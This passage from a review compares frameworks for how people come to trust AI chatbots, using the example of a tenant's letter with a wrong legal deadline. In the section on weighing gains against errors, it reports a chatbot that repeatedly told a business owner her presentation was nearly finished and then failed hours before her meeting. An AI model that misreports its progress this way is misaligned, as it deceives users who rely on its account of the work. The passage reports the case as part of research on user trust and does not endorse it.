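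Liao and Sundar also recommend cues that are expensive for developers to produce, such as outside certification, because these are harder to fake. Some cues have become much cheaper to produce since 2022. Liao and Sundar gave a user-friendly display that explains an AI's decision as an example of a relatively expensive cue. A chatbot can now write a plausible explanation in seconds, even for a wrong answer like those in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

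### Where an assessment goes wrong

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, look more closely at how users interpret cues. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM) borrows from theories of how people judge each other's personalities. Someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes may conclude that the person is extraverted. Whether such a judgement is accurate depends on four things:

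- relevance: the cue really does indicate the quality
- availability: the observer has access to the cue
- detection: the observer notices it
- utilisation: the observer interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight

The source links of the invented chatbot Theta, for example, were relevant and available, but people opened one in only 26% of cases. When Theta was wrong, they rejected its answer 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had left the links closed. If people opened sources equally often for right and wrong answers, they rejected about 27% of the wrong ones overall:

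0.26 × 0.37 + 0.74 × 0.24 ≈ 0.27

If everyone had opened a source but used it no better, the figure would have been 37%. If the same 26% had opened sources and used them perfectly, it would have been 44%. These are rough estimates, because people who chose to open a source may have been more careful to begin with. Still, they suggest that making links more prominent would solve only part of the problem.

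TrAM also distinguishes accurate judgements from justified ones. If nothing in the letter suggests that its deadline is wrong, the tenant may use every available cue reasonably and still trust the letter too much. Schlicker and colleagues argue that the remedy in such cases is to provide better cues rather than accuse the user of poor calibration.

In TrAM, a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on what the user needs. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a medical system that is 85% accurate, which a novice who would do worse alone may reasonably consider trustworthy, while an expert might require 95%. Users therefore have to know their own standards, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest encouraging them to state these explicitly. Writing a detailed prompt might help users do so, because a tenant who asks for "any legal deadline that applies" has named something the letter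 must get right.

Other people's opinions are also cues, and they can mislead when those people have different standards. They could also mislead when prompting skill differs, since a colleague who writes excellent prompts may honestly recommend a chatbot that works much less well for someone who writes vague ones. *It would work for me too* (2022), a study of programmers' trust in code-generating tools, criticises MATCH for concentrating on individual users and not explicitly considering their social setting. TrAM fills much of this gap by tracing how one person's assessment becomes a cue for the next person.

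### Differences between people and situations

Two other frameworks start with the user. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers published between 2002 and 2013. They sorted the causes of differences in trust into three layers:

- dispositional trust, a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which culture, age, gender and personality can affect
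- situational trust, which depends on the circumstances, such as the risk or the user's workload
- learned trust, which comes from experience

The layers of trust fit many findings about chatbots. Shaw and Nave found a link between trust in AI and following wrong answers, which could reflect disposition, while the bonus in their study is a situational factor. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback affected reliance, which is an example of learned trust.

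Hoff and Bashir reviewed studies of older automation, and little in their three-layer model of trust deals with prompts. Skill at prompting presumably affects learned trust, which comes from experience, because people who write better prompts get better answers. They may then expect too much when they write a careless prompt.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) adapts the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory of child development. It places the user and a chatbot that remembers past conversations at the centre, surrounded by the immediate setting, connections between settings such as home and work, decisions by the company, the wider culture, and time.

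Users and chatbots also change each other. A chatbot with a memory can adapt when a user rates answers, rephrases requests or drops a topic. The user learns which wording works, and both settle into routines. By the 500th conversation, the chatbot is not quite the same as it was in the tenth. Fabes and colleagues point out that an experiment with one ten-minute session can't detect such changes. Most experiments on trust in chatbots are of this kind, so their results apply more to first encounters than to long-term use.

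To illustrate how the layers combine, Fabes and colleagues imagine two people whose chatbots gently challenge their plans. Person A is young, good with AI, optimistic about technology and has had 800 conversations with a research tool. The challenge raises A's trust. Person B is older, lonely, worried by news coverage and new to a companion chatbot, and takes a similar challenge as rejection. The example is plausible, but the two people differ in so many ways that it can't show which difference matters. The framework could also explain the opposite result, in which B welcomes the challenge and A resents it.

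### Weighing gains against errors

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) question whether trust explains why people keep using chatbots. They studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews in homes and offices. All the main participants used a chatbot daily. Many said chatbots made them more capable, for example by helping them write emails, understand their emotions or deal with institutions.

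Serious errors often didn't change how these people used chatbots. A business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it repeatedly said the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot, partly because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult. A medical student who received an invented figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

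Beacock and colleagues conclude that participants weighed gains in their own agency, meaning their ability to shape their lives, against the possible cost of errors. They were judging themselves more than the machine. In simplified form, people use a chatbot when:

perceived gain > perceived chance of error × cost of an error

Suppose the tenant would lose 60 minutes because of a wrong deadline. If the letter saves 20 minutes, it is worth using as long as the chance of error is below one in three. If the tenant also values feeling able to stand up to the landlord, and puts the total gain at 50 minutes, they could accept a chance of error of up to five in six. A large gain can therefore keep people using a chatbot they consider unreliable.

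This rule still depends on trust, because the perceived chance of error is a belief about how reliable the chatbot is. One participant said that using it was worth the risk if the output was rarely wrong and a mistake would do little harm, which is a judgement about trustworthiness as well as gains. The account explains why people keep using a chatbot more convincingly than why they believe a particular answer.

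Recruiting daily users also favours the study's conclusion, because people who gave up on chatbots after a bad error were unlikely to be in the sample. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the study, and several of the researchers work there. The researchers acknowledge that the sample isn't representative and that interviews can't establish causes. They also caution that people may feel more capable without being better off.

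*Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI for emotional support, supports part of the account. Most participants (21) described having control over their conversations. One preferred the word "discernment" to "trust" and treated the AI's answers as one piece of information among others. However, most participants thought the relevant question was about users in general, so their answers may describe how they think people should behave.

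### One wrong letter

The frameworks lead to different predictions about the tenant's letter, and to different remedies. Several don't mention such a case, so the table applies their general claims to it.

| Framework | Prediction for the tenant | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cue and action routes | Polish raises trust, and control over the prompt may raise it further | Show clearer cues and give users an easy way to check |
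| MATCH | Without legal knowledge, the tenant relies on shortcuts and trusts the letter | Replace misleading cues with warranted ones, and help users examine them |
| TrAM | Trust is too high if signs of the error are missing, unnoticed or misread | Find out which step failed, then supply the cue, make it visible or teach its meaning |
| Three layers of trust | Trust depends on disposition, the stakes and earlier answers | Fit training and design to the layer responsible |
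| User-in-Context | Trust depends on the tenant, the setting and the history with this chatbot | Examine each layer, and adjust how often the chatbot challenges the user |
| Agency account | The tenant sends the letter if the gain seems worth the risk, and may keep using the chatbot after the error | Measure whether users become more capable, not only whether they feel so |

Only the two-route account gives a clear reason to expect that writing the prompt will itself increase trust. To test this, researchers could show the same incorrect letter to people who wrote the prompt and to people who only read it. If the writers trusted the letter more, the cause would be something other than its appearance, such as a sense of control or a feeling that the letter was partly their own work. TrAM would predict no difference unless writing the prompt changed which cues people noticed or how they weighed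 them.

### Which predictions have researchers tested?

The cue route has had the most direct tests, with mixed results. Mao and colleagues designed their experiment with the AI panel to test it, but the extra functions didn't reliably change trust. In the experiments with voices, the cue only made answers seem more accurate.

In *Chat but Verify*, Mengqi Liao (not the Liao behind MATCH) and Sundar tested both routes. They varied how conversational a chatbot seemed and whether it had no verification feature, displayed a verification cue, required people to verify, or let them choose to. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the versions in which people could or had to verify lowered trust in an assistant that gave misleading information. That supports the claim that actions matter. But Liao and Sundar found no difference in how much agency people felt, so the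 experiment doesn't support the idea that a sense of control explains the effect.

The result also shows that taking an action doesn't always increase trust. Checking an answer can reveal an error, whereas rewriting a prompt may only produce a more attractive answer. The coaching experiments by Chen and colleagues can't show whether writing prompts itself raises trust, because every participant wrote them.

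MATCH's most testable prediction is that people who are motivated and able to examine an answer will respond less to irrelevant cues. In Shaw and Nave's study, a bonus and feedback improved people's judgement, which is consistent with this prediction, but the researchers didn't vary how the answers looked. In the study by Ventura and colleagues, the accuracy of an image classifier's predictions had little influence on trust, which suggests that the available cues were poor guides to accuracy. MATCH allows for poor cues, so this result doesn't count against it.

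Researchers have used MATCH's terms more often than they have tested the model. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), for example, uses it as the theoretical framework for studying how programmers' trust develops. Such studies can show that MATCH's categories are useful, but not that it makes predictions other models don't.

TrAM is easier to test in principle because its steps are separate. For example, teaching people how to interpret a cue shouldn't help until they notice it. A test would have to measure each step independently, or researchers could explain any failure afterwards by saying that people missed or misread the cue. He and Liu's experiment with source layouts comes close because it recorded contact with sources separately from trust, but it didn't measure whether people judged claims correctly.

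Hoff and Bashir's layers and the User-in-Context framework can fit almost any result. If a warning works for one person and not another, the cause could be disposition, circumstances or past experience. Fabes and colleagues accept this limitation and call their framework descriptive, not causal. It is still useful as a list of things to measure, particularly how long someone has used a chatbot.

The agency account could also be made to fit any result. If someone keeps using a chatbot after an error, the gains must have outweighed the harm from the error, and if they stop, the gains must have been too small. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure perceived gains before the error and then test whether they predict who continues. They could also vary the gain and the error rate separately. Jones and colleagues found that four wrong answers with feedback sharply reduced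 reliance, which suggests that errors do matter when users learn about them. But those participants were answering quiz questions and had little agency to gain.

### The user's part in the answer

Most of these frameworks treat quality as a property of the system that the user tries to judge. With a chatbot, the user also affects the quality of the answer. Suppose again that a chatbot is right 90% of the time with complete prompts and 50% of the time with incomplete ones, and that two people each expect it to be right 70% of the time. If one always writes complete prompts and the other never does, the first trusts the chatbot too little and the second too much, even though they trust it equally.

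TrAM would need the smallest change to include prompting skill. Schlicker and colleagues already allow a system to be more trustworthy for one person than for another, for example when software detects skin cancer less accurately on dark skin. A user's prompting skill could affect actual trustworthiness in a similar way. Users would then have to judge their own prompts as well as the chatbot, but the French pupils could barely tell good prompts from bad ones.

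The User-in-Context framework comes closest to including the user's role, because in it the user's behaviour partly shapes the chatbot. But it describes changes over many conversations, not the effect of a missing detail in one prompt.

None of the frameworks clearly predicts whom the tenant will blame after discovering the wrong deadline. One participant in *Generative Confidants* held AI users mostly responsible for mistakes. Beacock and colleagues found that people with little confidence in their own judgement tended to blame themselves when a chatbot performed badly, while more confident people were more likely to move on or try another chatbot. A tenant who blames the prompt may rewrite it and trust the chatbot as much as before. That would be reasonable if the prompt had left out the city, but it included the city, so the tenant has better reason to doubt the chatbot.
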